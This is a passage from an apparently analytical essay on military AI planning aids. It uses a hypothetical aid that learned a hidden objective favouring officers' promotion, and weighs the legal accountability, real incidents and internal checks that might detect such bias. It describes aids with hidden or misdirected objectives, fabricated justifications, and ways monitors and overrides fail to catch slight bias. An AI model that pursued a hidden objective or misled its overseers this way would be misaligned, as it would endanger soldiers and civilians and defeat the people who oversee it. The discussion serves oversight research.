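An officer who uses a classified aid bought from a vendor may have less access than any auditor in these experiments. The officer sees the plans the aid offers during normal work, but may have no test copy to question repeatedly. The techniques that did best in AuditBench need control over the raw input, which a finished product with buttons and maps is unlikely to give its users. The weights and training data may be trade secrets. Some governments can negotiate for more access, but the arrangements for particular military aids are mostly not public.

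Secrecy also keeps out independent researchers who could help. They can study AuditBench because Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, but they cannot do the same with an aid whose inputs are intelligence reports. Existing security procedures do not make up for their absence. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model inside a government agency can pose a risk functionally indistinguishable from a human insider's, but that insider-risk programmes have not yet adapted to it.

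*A research agenda for secret loyalties* advises governments to buy AI from several vendors and to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate. Separate sourcing matters because someone who can tamper with an aid may also be able to tamper with the software that monitors it. Independent tools would also help in the promotion case, if their users know to look for a career motive. Buying from several vendors would help less if they all train their aids on the same officers' approval.

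The information needed to discover such a motive may also be split between organisations. A vendor can know exactly how it trained an aid but lack clearance to see which plans commanders chose or what happened to the battalions. The army has those records, along with the evaluation reports and promotion lists, but may not know what the training rewarded. Either could therefore go for years without any reason to suspect the aid.

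## Who is answerable for an aid's objective under present law and command rules?

It is hard to say who should answer for an aid's objective when the vendor knows how it trained the aid but only the army knows what the aid's plans led to. Suppose the vendor trained the battalion commander's planning aid on which drafts officers accepted, and this accidentally taught it to favour promotion. The aid recommends the air assault on the nearly empty hilltop, and the commander agrees. Two soldiers die in a helicopter crash, and the road goes unguarded for a week. The table shows what each group in the chain would probably have chosen, known and been able to change.

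| Who | Chose the metric? | Knew what it rewarded? | Could change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's engineers | Yes, they chose acceptance of drafts | In part, but they couldn't see why officers accepted a draft | Yes, by retraining the aid |
| Officials who bought the aid | Only if the contract named a metric | Probably not | Yes, if the contract lets them demand it |
| Officials who fitted it into the headquarters | Perhaps, if they agreed to send acceptance records to the vendor | Perhaps, since they knew both the software and the officers | In part, by withholding the records |
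| Staff officers who ran it | No, though their clicks supplied the data | They might have noticed which drafts pleased superiors | No, they could only reject drafts |
| Battalion commander | No | Perhaps, from how well the plans went down with the colonel | No, but the commander could stop using the aid |

An army would normally hold the commander answerable for the two deaths, although the commander had almost no say in how the vendor trained the aid. The engineers had the most control over the objective, but they may never hear about the crash.

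Responsibility is easier to assign if someone planted the objective on purpose, because that person chose it, knew about it and could have removed it. A buyer whom a vendor deceives usually has remedies in contract and fraud law, and prosecutors may also step in, as they did over Practice Fusion's sponsored medical alerts. If the objective arose by accident, nobody lied, and the vendor may have delivered exactly what the contract required.

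The soldiers' families would also find it hard to sue in the United States. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), service members and their families generally can't sue the government over injuries that arise from military service. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch, a contractor can avoid liability for a bad design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A contract for "better plans" may not specify the training objective as precisely as a drawing specifies a hatch. That would weaken the vendor's defence, but how courts would apply this test to a trained model is uncertain.

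### The officials who fit an aid into a headquarters

Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) argue in *Integrators at War* that people overlook the *integrators* in this chain, who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. Integrators tell developers how a headquarters works and teach officers what the output means. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame either "design faults" or "user error" and don't consider the integrators' role.

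The paper is about advice to political and military leaders on whether to go to war, but much of it also applies to a battalion's planning aid. It compares AI advice with cryptography. In 1942 the Japanese navy kept reusing codewords for locations, which helped American codebreakers work out that it was about to attack Midway. This was a failure of integration, because better training would have taught the users to vary their codewords. Still, the users of a code know what they want from it, and they can find out that it has failed when the enemy acts on an intercepted message. People who ask an AI system for advice often can't specify what they want beyond the right advice, and nobody can know what would have happened if they had decided differently.

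This vagueness gives integrators influence over an aid's objective, because somebody has to turn "the right advice" into something measurable. Müller and colleagues recommend that developers, users and integrators write the specifications together, and that user feedback later refine the system. This process could also bring officers' career interests into the training data. An integrator who agrees to send the vendor a record of accepted drafts has helped choose the objective, perhaps without realising it.

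The paper's argument is conceptual, and it doesn't measure how often integration causes failures. Some teams don't divide the work this way. The developers in the tent at Fort Campbell worked beside the soldiers who would use their tools, so the same few people may have done all three jobs. That makes responsibility easier to assign, but people outside the team might not know enough to question the metric.

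### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09. According to Military Times, the 2023 version requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and legal review, and senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

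Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that none of this applies to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks plans for commanders. They say policymakers have paid little attention to decision aids because they presume that an aid which only shapes the use of force leaves human judgement intact. This presumption is flawed, they argue, because the aid structures the decision before the human gets to it.

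The directive would still cover some decision aids, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out potential targets to an operator and help prioritise them, as long as the operator still selects what to engage. For example, it would cover software inside a missile battery that ranks approaching aircraft, but probably not similar software on a headquarters laptop that isn't connected to a weapon.

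Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to aids. The extended directive would require one named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review every such target carefully, and the system would have to keep readable records of its reasoning. They want to prevent failures such as an aid learning to favour low-value targets because those are easy to confirm. Researchers have seen failures of this general kind in experiments with advanced models, though the memo doesn't report one in a fielded aid. Such an aid might also help the careers of those who use it, since a long list of confirmed strikes looks good in a report.

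These changes would help investigators after a bad strike, but they would do less to address problems with the aid's objective. The person accountable for an engagement would be in the chain of command and probably had no part in choosing what the aid's training rewarded. Many harmful plans, such as one that skips vehicle servicing until the report is in, also involve no engagement. The directive's central rule is about human judgement, which the commander in the hilltop example did exercise. The testing rules would be more useful if testers checked which plans the aid ranks first as well as whether the plans work.

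### Does a weapons review reach a decision aid?

International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, has its own review procedure. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

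A planning aid can't injure anybody, so it is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. The argument for reviewing one is that "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and that software that selects what a targeting cell looks at changes how an army fights. Müller and colleagues write that Article 36 arguably applies even to systems that advise on going to war. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend making legal reviews of aids mandatory, which implies that they don't think the present duty is clear enough. The case for review seems strong for an aid that nominates targets, weak for one that schedules trucks, and somewhere in between for most planning software.

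Even a thorough review might pass an aid tuned to help officers win promotion, because the reviewer asks whether the law prohibits its use, and no rule of humanitarian law forbids a plan because it would look good in an evaluation report. The reviewer also has to predict what the system will do, and Müller and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict this conclusively for AI. If the vendor keeps retraining the aid on officers' approval, the version in service two years later may behave differently from the one the lawyers examined.

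### Precautions in attack

Article 57 of the same protocol regulates the attack itself. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians, and refrain from attacks in which that harm would be excessive. These duties still apply when a machine recommended the target. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Greipl points out that Article 57 is one of the few places where humanitarian law clearly implies a human decision-maker.

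The bombing of a school in Minab on the first day of the 2026 Iran war shows why verification matters. Military Times reports that a Tomahawk missile killed at least 168 people there, according to UN and Iranian officials, more than 100 of them under 12. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016. The school had a website and was active on social media. American military investigators said that US forces probably carried out the strike, but the Pentagon had not released their findings by mid-September.

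It is unclear whether an aid nominated the school. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that outdated data in the system was the likely cause, and that questions remain about the role of the Maven Smart System. He also reports that Palantir, Maven's developer, has since changed it to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. If outdated data was the cause, the people who planned the strike still had a duty to check what they feasibly could, but it was the company that had the power to make Maven check the intelligence behind every later recommendation.

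Article 57 also contains a rule that bears directly on target rankings. If several military objectives would give a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose that destroying either of two bridges would cut an enemy supply route. Attacking the rail bridge would probably kill 2 civilians, and attacking the road bridge 6, but the road bridge is in full view of the press. An aid tuned to promotion could list the road bridge first and leave the other out. A commander who knew about both bridges would break the rule by following that advice, but one who did not know about the rail bridge could say that no choice was available. An investigator would then have to ask whether the staff should have found the rail bridge by checking a map.

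Greipl would extend the idea of control to the whole life of a system, from the decision to invest in it to evaluation after use. Her example is an aid that identifies threats by the way people walk, and flags a disabled civilian as a threat because its training data included too few disabled people. Her approach locates the mistake more accurately than blaming the last person to approve the strike. But it makes legal liability harder to establish, because a programmer who chose the training data two years earlier did not "plan or decide upon an attack" in any ordinary sense.

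The hilltop assault would endanger few civilians, so Article 57 would barely restrict it. Humanitarian law mainly protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, and places few limits on an army that loses its own soldiers to a bad plan.

British targeting practice includes a broader check. According to War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. In the article's example, intelligence has located an enemy commander who is quietly taking part in ceasefire talks. Killing him would be lawful but would almost certainly end the talks. An aid tuned to help officers win promotion might well favour the strike, because officers' annual reports would record the successful strike but not the lost ceasefire. The policy adviser is more likely than the lawyer to object, but has no fixed rule to apply, and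 the objection may not lead anyone to ask why the aid ranked the strike first.

### Two senses of command responsibility

Soldiers often use "command responsibility" to mean that commanders answer for everything their units do or fail to do. In this sense, a general could dismiss the battalion commander over the hilltop without showing that anyone broke the law. This simple rule gives commanders a reason to question their software. But it takes effect only when a superior is unhappy with the result, and an aid tuned to promotion produces plans that superiors tend to like.

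Command responsibility has a narrower meaning in international criminal law. A commander is liable for war crimes by subordinates if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Liability therefore requires a crime by a subordinate, and software is neither a subordinate nor able to commit a crime.

Suppose an aid leaves a clinic out of its estimate and so predicts that a strike will kill 3 civilians, but the strike kills 30. If the operator believed the estimate, there may be no crime, because the statute of the International Criminal Court requires the attacker to know that the harm will be clearly excessive. The commander would then have no subordinate's crime to answer for. But if the next five strikes also killed ten times as many people as the aid predicted, a commander who kept ordering strikes on its estimates would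 struggle to claim ignorance.

The same reasoning applies to an aid's objective. A commander who has seen the pattern is easier to blame for the objective than one who had no reason to suspect it. This gives commanders who benefit from the aid an unfortunate legal incentive not to look into how it works. The law limits that incentive by applying a standard of what the commander *should* have known, but only where there is a war crime.

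### The case that existing duties suffice

A military lawyer could object that this concern about the software is exaggerated. Armies have always relied on advice from people with motives of their own, such as staff officers who want to please and allies who want support. The law regulates what the commander does with the advice, not the adviser's motives. A commander who bombs a building on an aid's recommendation, without making a check that was feasible, is at fault in the same way as one who relies on a careless lieutenant. New rules for aids could even give commanders an excuse, since they could say that the software had passed its review.

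This makes a lot of sense because it keeps responsibility with people who can refuse to act, and it doesn't depend on lawyers agreeing about what counts as AI. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, made a related point at the September hearing that Military Times covered. He said that if commanders decide a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within limits that humans set.

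The argument is weaker when checking is impractical. War on the Rocks calculates that the widely cited figure of a thousand strikes in 24 hours during the Iran war leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. This assumes that a single team makes every decision, whereas twenty teams working in parallel would have almost half an hour for each. As with Lavender, the time for checking depends partly on how many people the army assigns, and the officials who decide that are rarely the ones who approve the strikes.

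The comparison with a careless lieutenant is also limited, because a commander gets to know a lieutenant's motives over months and can ask other officers about them. A new aid may bring the same bias to hundreds of battalions, and none of their commanders could discover it by watching one subordinate. War on the Rocks argues that commanders have every incentive to want legal and ethical checks, because a wrong decision could end their careers and possibly put them in prison. This is persuasive for unlawful strikes, but when a plan is lawful and merely looks better than it is, concern for their careers gives commanders a reason to accept the aid's advice.

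Existing duties therefore seem adequate for attacks that people could have recognised as unlawful, and for deliberate fraud by a vendor. They cover much less when an objective that nobody intended makes an aid's plans worse but still lawful.

### Civilian AI law and international commitments

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers, but it exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sold the same planner to a civilian rescue service, the Act would apply to that use. The Act also treats software that employers use to decide promotions as high-risk, and requires testing, documentation and human oversight. It would not impose these requirements on an army's purely military version of the same software.

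The EU's lawmakers justified the exemption partly by saying that public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in military activities. But the relevant rules of international law deal mainly with harm to protected people, so an objective that harms only the mission can fall outside both the Act and those rules. In *Integrators at War*, Müller and colleagues note that the Act concentrates on providers and deployers of AI. They write about developers and integrators instead, to draw more attention to the people involved.

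International talks have mostly concerned machines that act without a person, such as the lethal autonomous weapons in the long-running UN discussions in Geneva. Keating recalls that in 2024 the United States and China stated that AI systems should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons. A commander's planning aid is compatible with that commitment because a human still decides.

Some voluntary commitments come closer. NATO's principles for military AI include accountability and traceability. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, asks states to give military AI explicit, well-defined uses and to design it to fulfil them. An aid that secretly advances careers would plainly not meet that standard, but the declaration is not legally binding, and a state could breach it without knowing.

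### Washington in 2026

In January, the Pentagon adopted a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, it calls for giving all the department's personnel advanced AI tools at every classification level. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Some may be useless, but removing them quickly makes it easier for a metric to enter service without review.

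The department has few staff for such reviews, according to a report of 14 October by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division for responsible AI had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February. As of April, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI. A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, complained of "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

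The GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles. A buyer would normally write down what an aid is for in those requirements. Three of the officials did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

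Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, three in ten would fit a true share from about 7 to 65 percent. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But the principles come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the memo is "not a department instruction", so an official who ignores the principles has not necessarily broken a rule.

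The Pentagon's ability to learn from civilian deaths has also weakened. A review by its inspector general, released in May, found that its civilian-harm programme had lost or reassigned staff, funding for a data platform had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Comparing an aid's estimates with actual deaths would be the clearest way to show that it consistently undercounts civilians, but somebody has to collect the records of those deaths in one place.

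Military Times reported these findings when it covered a hearing on 16 September before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body that holds hearings but doesn't write legislation. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved in an incident, which the law doesn't specifically require. This would help with cases like Minab, but it would not reveal what an aid optimises for, and it would miss every bad plan that harmed no civilians.

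Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that under section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, a cross-functional team will develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. They want the Pentagon to fund more testing of systems that contribute to decisions on the use of force before the framework is ready. How much the framework helps in the promotion case will depend largely on whether it covers what a model's training rewarded or only how accurately the model performs.

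### Who sets a model's limits

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has raised the question of how much say a developer should have. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that the two had feuded for months. American forces used Anthropic's tools in the attack on Iran within hours after President Trump declared that the government would stop using them. Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles.

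In a later letter, three Democratic senators accused the Pentagon of harassing a leading AI vendor that was reluctant to let its products be used in fully autonomous strikes, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. The letter didn't name the vendor, which was evidently Anthropic.

Both sides have reasonable arguments. A developer may know better than anyone where its model is unreliable, and can refuse to sell it for uses it considers too dangerous. A government can reply that it answers to voters and courts for how it fights, and that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations its forces may carry out.

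The dispute, however, was about which tasks a model may perform, and an aid can have a bad objective within a task that everyone allows. For example, ranking three river crossings for a commander would not break a ban on autonomous strikes, whatever objective the ranking served. The limits were also stated openly enough for the two sides to argue about them. If a developer instead trained a model to quietly steer officers away from plans the developer disliked, the model would have a hidden objective, even if the developer's motive was good.

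According to War on the Rocks, Maven ran Claude inside Palantir's system during the Iran war, so "the developer" was at least two companies. One trained the model, and the other decided what information it received and how its answers appeared on the screen. If such a system favoured certain plans, each company could reasonably suspect the other's work. The ban suggests that buyers may be slow to replace a model once commands depend on it, though nobody would expect them to remove one within hours.

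### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report circulated that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported this on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), and other outlets have repeated the details. The account is plausible but unconfirmed. It relies on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

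According to The Indian Express, the error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot details from the ship's manifest, along with classified signals intelligence and open-source information. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, which went out to the military. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, or what the ship was really carrying.

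Humans were in the loop at every stage. The analyst could have checked the manifest against the chatbot's answer. The report then reached officials who, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, treated it as regular intelligence. Others planned an interception, armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials found the mistake when they looked more closely at the report. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts who checked the underlying information, but Keating writes that CNN's report doesn't establish exactly how the error came to light.

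So human review did stop the operation, but very late. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information about what checks took place before the report reached the people preparing the operation. CNN quoted descriptions of the report as "entirely false" and as having "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes both phrases to one source, while other outlets attribute them to two. The second phrase is an unverifiable judgement about what China might have done.

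The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that AI put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, which decision-makers are used to trusting. In the Israeli experiments, personnel were warier of strikes that a machine had recommended. But people can't be wary in this way if they don't know a machine was involved, and officials seem to have learned that AI had been used only when they re-examined the report.

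Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but the public account doesn't show whether the analyst trusted the chatbot, ran out of time or misunderstood its answer. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports faster. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to feel confident without knowing.

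It is also unclear who was answerable. The underlying intelligence came from a special operations command in Hawaii, an analyst at Special Operations Command wrote the report, and the ship was in a region where Central Command is responsible for American forces. Officials told CNN that there was no single standard for checking AI-generated information, so the analyst may have done poor work without breaking any specific rule about chatbots. One source familiar with military policy said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

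Nothing in the reports suggests that the chatbot had a hidden objective. One false identification is only an error, whereas a chatbot that regularly found weapons in ambiguous manifests because analysts had rewarded it for dramatic findings would have such an objective. A source told CNN that similar fabrications had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, but no one has reported that they favor the same kind of conclusion.

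The mistake was also easier to catch than a biased ranking would be, because analysts can check a ship's cargo against other intelligence and a plan to board a Chinese vessel invites scrutiny. The senators have asked inspectors general to investigate both this case and Minab. For the ship, an inspector could learn most of what matters by finding out who typed in the manifest, who released the report and what each of them checked. To investigate an aid that favoured its user's career, the inspector would also need the vendor's training records and a reason to ask for them.

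## Which checks inside a command would reveal a misdirected aid?

An inspector needs a reason to ask for a vendor's training records, and in the promotion case that reason would probably have to come from inside the army. Commands can check their software in many ways, but most of these checks are meant to catch bad advice, and the battalion commander's aid mostly gives good advice. It slightly favours the plan that would be more visible to the colonel, and only in close calls, so a check must be able to reveal that bias to be useful here.

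### A person who approves every plan

The best evidence on human approval comes from hiring and lending, where researchers can measure bias. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. Some had no aid, some had an aid that ignored gender and nationality, and some had one that strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the aid might lead them to discriminate, and the screen displayed the aid's preferences. They still followed the biased aid as often as the second group followed the fair one.

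Some participants may have followed the biased aid because they expected to earn more. The researchers paid people according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and the biased models were more accurate on the researchers' own data than the fair ones (about 92 percent against 85). If that was their motive, the experiment is even closer to the promotion case, in which the person approving the advice gains from the bias.

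Human review sometimes corrects an aid. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored gender fairness at each stage of recruiting, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations scored 0.699 at best on their own and 0.791 after recruiters had chosen among them, while recruiters who searched by hand instead scored 0.813. But recruiters know that gender bias is a common problem, and can often tell whether a shortlist is mostly men. Nobody has warned the battalion commander about a career bias, and the plans aren't labelled by how well they would look in a report.

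People may also be less likely to correct a machine's errors in one direction than in the other. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they thought an AI had given it. PsyPost reports that the unfairness left after their review was 22 percent larger than when the same grade came from a human colleague, but that the source made no difference when the grade was too generous. Perhaps the teachers mistook harshness for rigour. Military staff might make a similar mistake about an aid that favours plans with many patrols and countable results.

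A person who approves plans one at a time has a harder job than any of these people, because each plan the lean affects is sound, and approving it is the right decision.

### The West Point case against late overrides

Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, would put much less weight on the approver. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that late human overrides are the least trustworthy way to fix a military system's errors. In his example, a report links a threat to a white van, and then a white van appears. Soldiers can judge the van by its movements, its timing and how far it departs from local habits. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model. He adds that a tired soldier with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better when the situation is too new for the model.

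Somebody also has to decide how many missed attackers to accept to spare innocent drivers. Santoro wants the armed forces to make that choice in advance, in line with their doctrine and rules of engagement, and build it into the system. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing instead of questioning individual decisions.

Naval aviation offers some support. Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can. But unlike a plan for keeping a road open, a launch has an agreed standard of success, and its result shows whether the computer met it.

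Santoro also assumes that the designers chose the trade-off knowingly. If a vendor trained an aid on records of which drafts officers accepted, nobody decided how much of the mission to give up for a better report, and the design documents would not show the trade-off. Operators watching for drift would miss it too, because the aid would have leaned the same way since its first day.

In *Losing the Loop*, written for the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) come closest to answering this question directly. They call passive monitoring insufficient and want compulsory human checkpoints at set thresholds, outputs that people can question, and decision logs that auditors can inspect. They also observe that by the time human review begins, aids used in intelligence work have already narrowed the options people see.

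Late review is worth keeping for errors that somebody can recognise. It stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship, and a battalion planning next week's patrols has hours to think. But Santoro is right that the final reviewer is poorly placed to correct a slight bias.

### Explanations on the screen

An aid could explain each recommendation. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a report for the Georgetown University research centre CSET, that language models fabricate justifications, which tend to match what the user expects. They cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

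In a close call, the aid could justify its choice without fabricating anything. If it ranks a northern river crossing first because the colonel will be watching there, it can truthfully cite the crossing's firm banks.

Explanations can help when designers know which bias to explain. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared parole decisions people made alone, with an AI, and with an AI plus an explanation of its fairness, and reports that the explanations made the decisions fairer. But researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. In the Israeli targeting experiments, explanations made personnel more thoughtful but also reduced their extra caution towards the machine.

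### Disclosing the objective

If the explanation leaves out the career motive, the army could require the vendor to state it. Experiments with human advisers suggest that this can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, paired people estimating the value of a jar of coins with advisers who had examined the jar closely. Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, gives the details. The 147 participants were Carnegie Mellon University students, and the estimators saw each jar for only about ten seconds. The jars held $18.16 on average. Estimators and some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, while other advisers earned more when it was too high.

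| Adviser earned more for | Estimator told? | Average advice | Estimator's average error | Estimator's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | Yes | $16.48 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| A high estimate | No | $20.16 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| A high estimate | Yes | $24.16 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

When estimators knew about the conflict of interest, advisers inflated their advice by another $4. Estimators discounted the advice somewhat more, but not enough to offset the extra inflation. The increase in their errors was clearly statistically significant, while the fall in their earnings narrowly missed significance.

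The students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident. A second experiment, with 261 people and local house prices, avoided this problem. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested $236,137 on average when they did not disclose this and $255,394 when they had to handwrite a disclosure. Those who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,500.

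Cain and his co-authors give two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. Advisers expect listeners to discount the advice, so they overstate it to compensate, and they feel less guilty because they have given a warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments.

An aid that nobody retrains can't respond to a disclosure. But if an aid keeps learning from officers' approval and they start discounting the plans it favours, training could reward stronger arguments for those plans. Software doesn't feel guilt, but the vendor's engineers can feel that a disclosure in the manual has settled the matter.

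Even an exact warning may not help the listener much. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. For the population of the United States, the suggestion was either 422 million or 141 million. Some students read beforehand that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answer to be artificially high. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

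Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that experiments on disclosure have produced conflicting results. They argue that the experiments with favourable results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An aid that picked up its objective by accident isn't lying, and its vendor can't disclose an objective it doesn't know about. The vendor could truthfully state that it trained the aid on records of which drafts officers accepted, but a busy colonel would learn little from that.

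It also matters who reads the disclosure. Conflicts of interest harm patients and investors, so they have a reason to act on a warning. A battalion commander who reads that an aid favours plans that look good in evaluation reports might see this as an advantage. The disclosure would have to reach the colonel, or someone further up who had no stake in the battalion's reputation.

### Logs of overrides

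Probasco and colleagues recommend that units routinely log how they use an aid and how well it works. The simplest figure from such a log is how often officers override the aid, but that rate could make a biased aid look better than an unbiased one.

Suppose commanders in close calls override 10 percent of recommendations for the more visible plan and 30 percent of recommendations for the quieter one. Over 100 close calls, an even-handed aid recommends each kind 50 times, and commanders override it 20 times. An aid that always recommends the visible plan gets only 10 overrides. A headquarters that treats a low override rate as a sign of quality would prefer the second aid.

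A fuller log would record every plan the aid offered, their order, and how visible each would have been to the rater. Somebody would have to judge that visibility, because commanders are unlikely to enter it. Analysts could then count how often the aid ranked the most visible plan first. If it did so 60 percent of the time, the vendor could reply that the visible plans were often better, and the log wouldn't show whether that was true. The log would be more useful after a proper test had established that the aid favored visible plans, when the army wanted to know which past decisions this bias had affected.

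### A second aid, or a staff without one

A command could run the same problem through an aid from another supplier and look for disagreements. This would catch many ordinary faults, but the rate of agreement would not show whether one aid leans toward a certain kind of plan. Suppose the first aid prefers the visible plan in 60 percent of close calls, the second favors neither plan, and they choose independently. They would agree half the time, the same rate as two aids with no lean.

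The direction of their disagreements is more informative. In 100 close calls, the first aid alone picks the visible plan about 30 times and the second alone about 20 times. Analysts would need around 390 close calls to detect that difference reliably. They would see no difference if both aids had learned the same lean from the same officers.

If commanders choose between aids, competition between suppliers favours whichever one most helps the commanders' careers. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a study of advisers who care about their reputations, suggests that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But such competition protects the client, who in the promotion case is the commander.

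A staff could also compare the aid's plans with its own by drafting plans for one problem in ten before opening the aid. The human planners at Nellis needed about 19 minutes for their courses of action, so this would take little time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives a reason to draft before seeing the aid's answer. It compared an aid that recommends an answer with one that helps people test hypotheses. People performed equally well with both, so performance alone would not have revealed that recommendations shifted how much evidence they required before deciding.

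Planning without the aid is the best way to discover a missing option, such as the blockade that the aid left out when it proposed three assaults. It is less effective at revealing a career bias, because the staff officers know what their colonel likes and their plans may be biased the same way. If the aid learned its bias from officers like them, its plans and theirs might hardly differ.

### Reviewers outside the rating chain

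Planners from another brigade, or retired officers, have no stake in the battalion commander's report. They could read a quarter's plans together and look for a pattern, which someone approving one plan at a time can't do.

Telling reviewers what to look for could help a lot. In the experiment with secretly sponsored books, Salvi and colleagues found that most people missed the sponsorship because they never suspected anything. Only 22.3 percent of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but about 80 percent of the books this group named were sponsored. Suspicious reviewers might do similarly well, though a chatbot praising a book is easier to notice than the order in which an aid lists three plans.

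Outside reviewers were still promoted through the same system. If Hoecherl is right that people who do well under a metric are slow to question it, some reviewers will sincerely judge that the visible plan is better. The army could reduce this effect by removing names, dates and any mention of who would be watching from the plans before the reviewers read them.

### A blind test with paired plans

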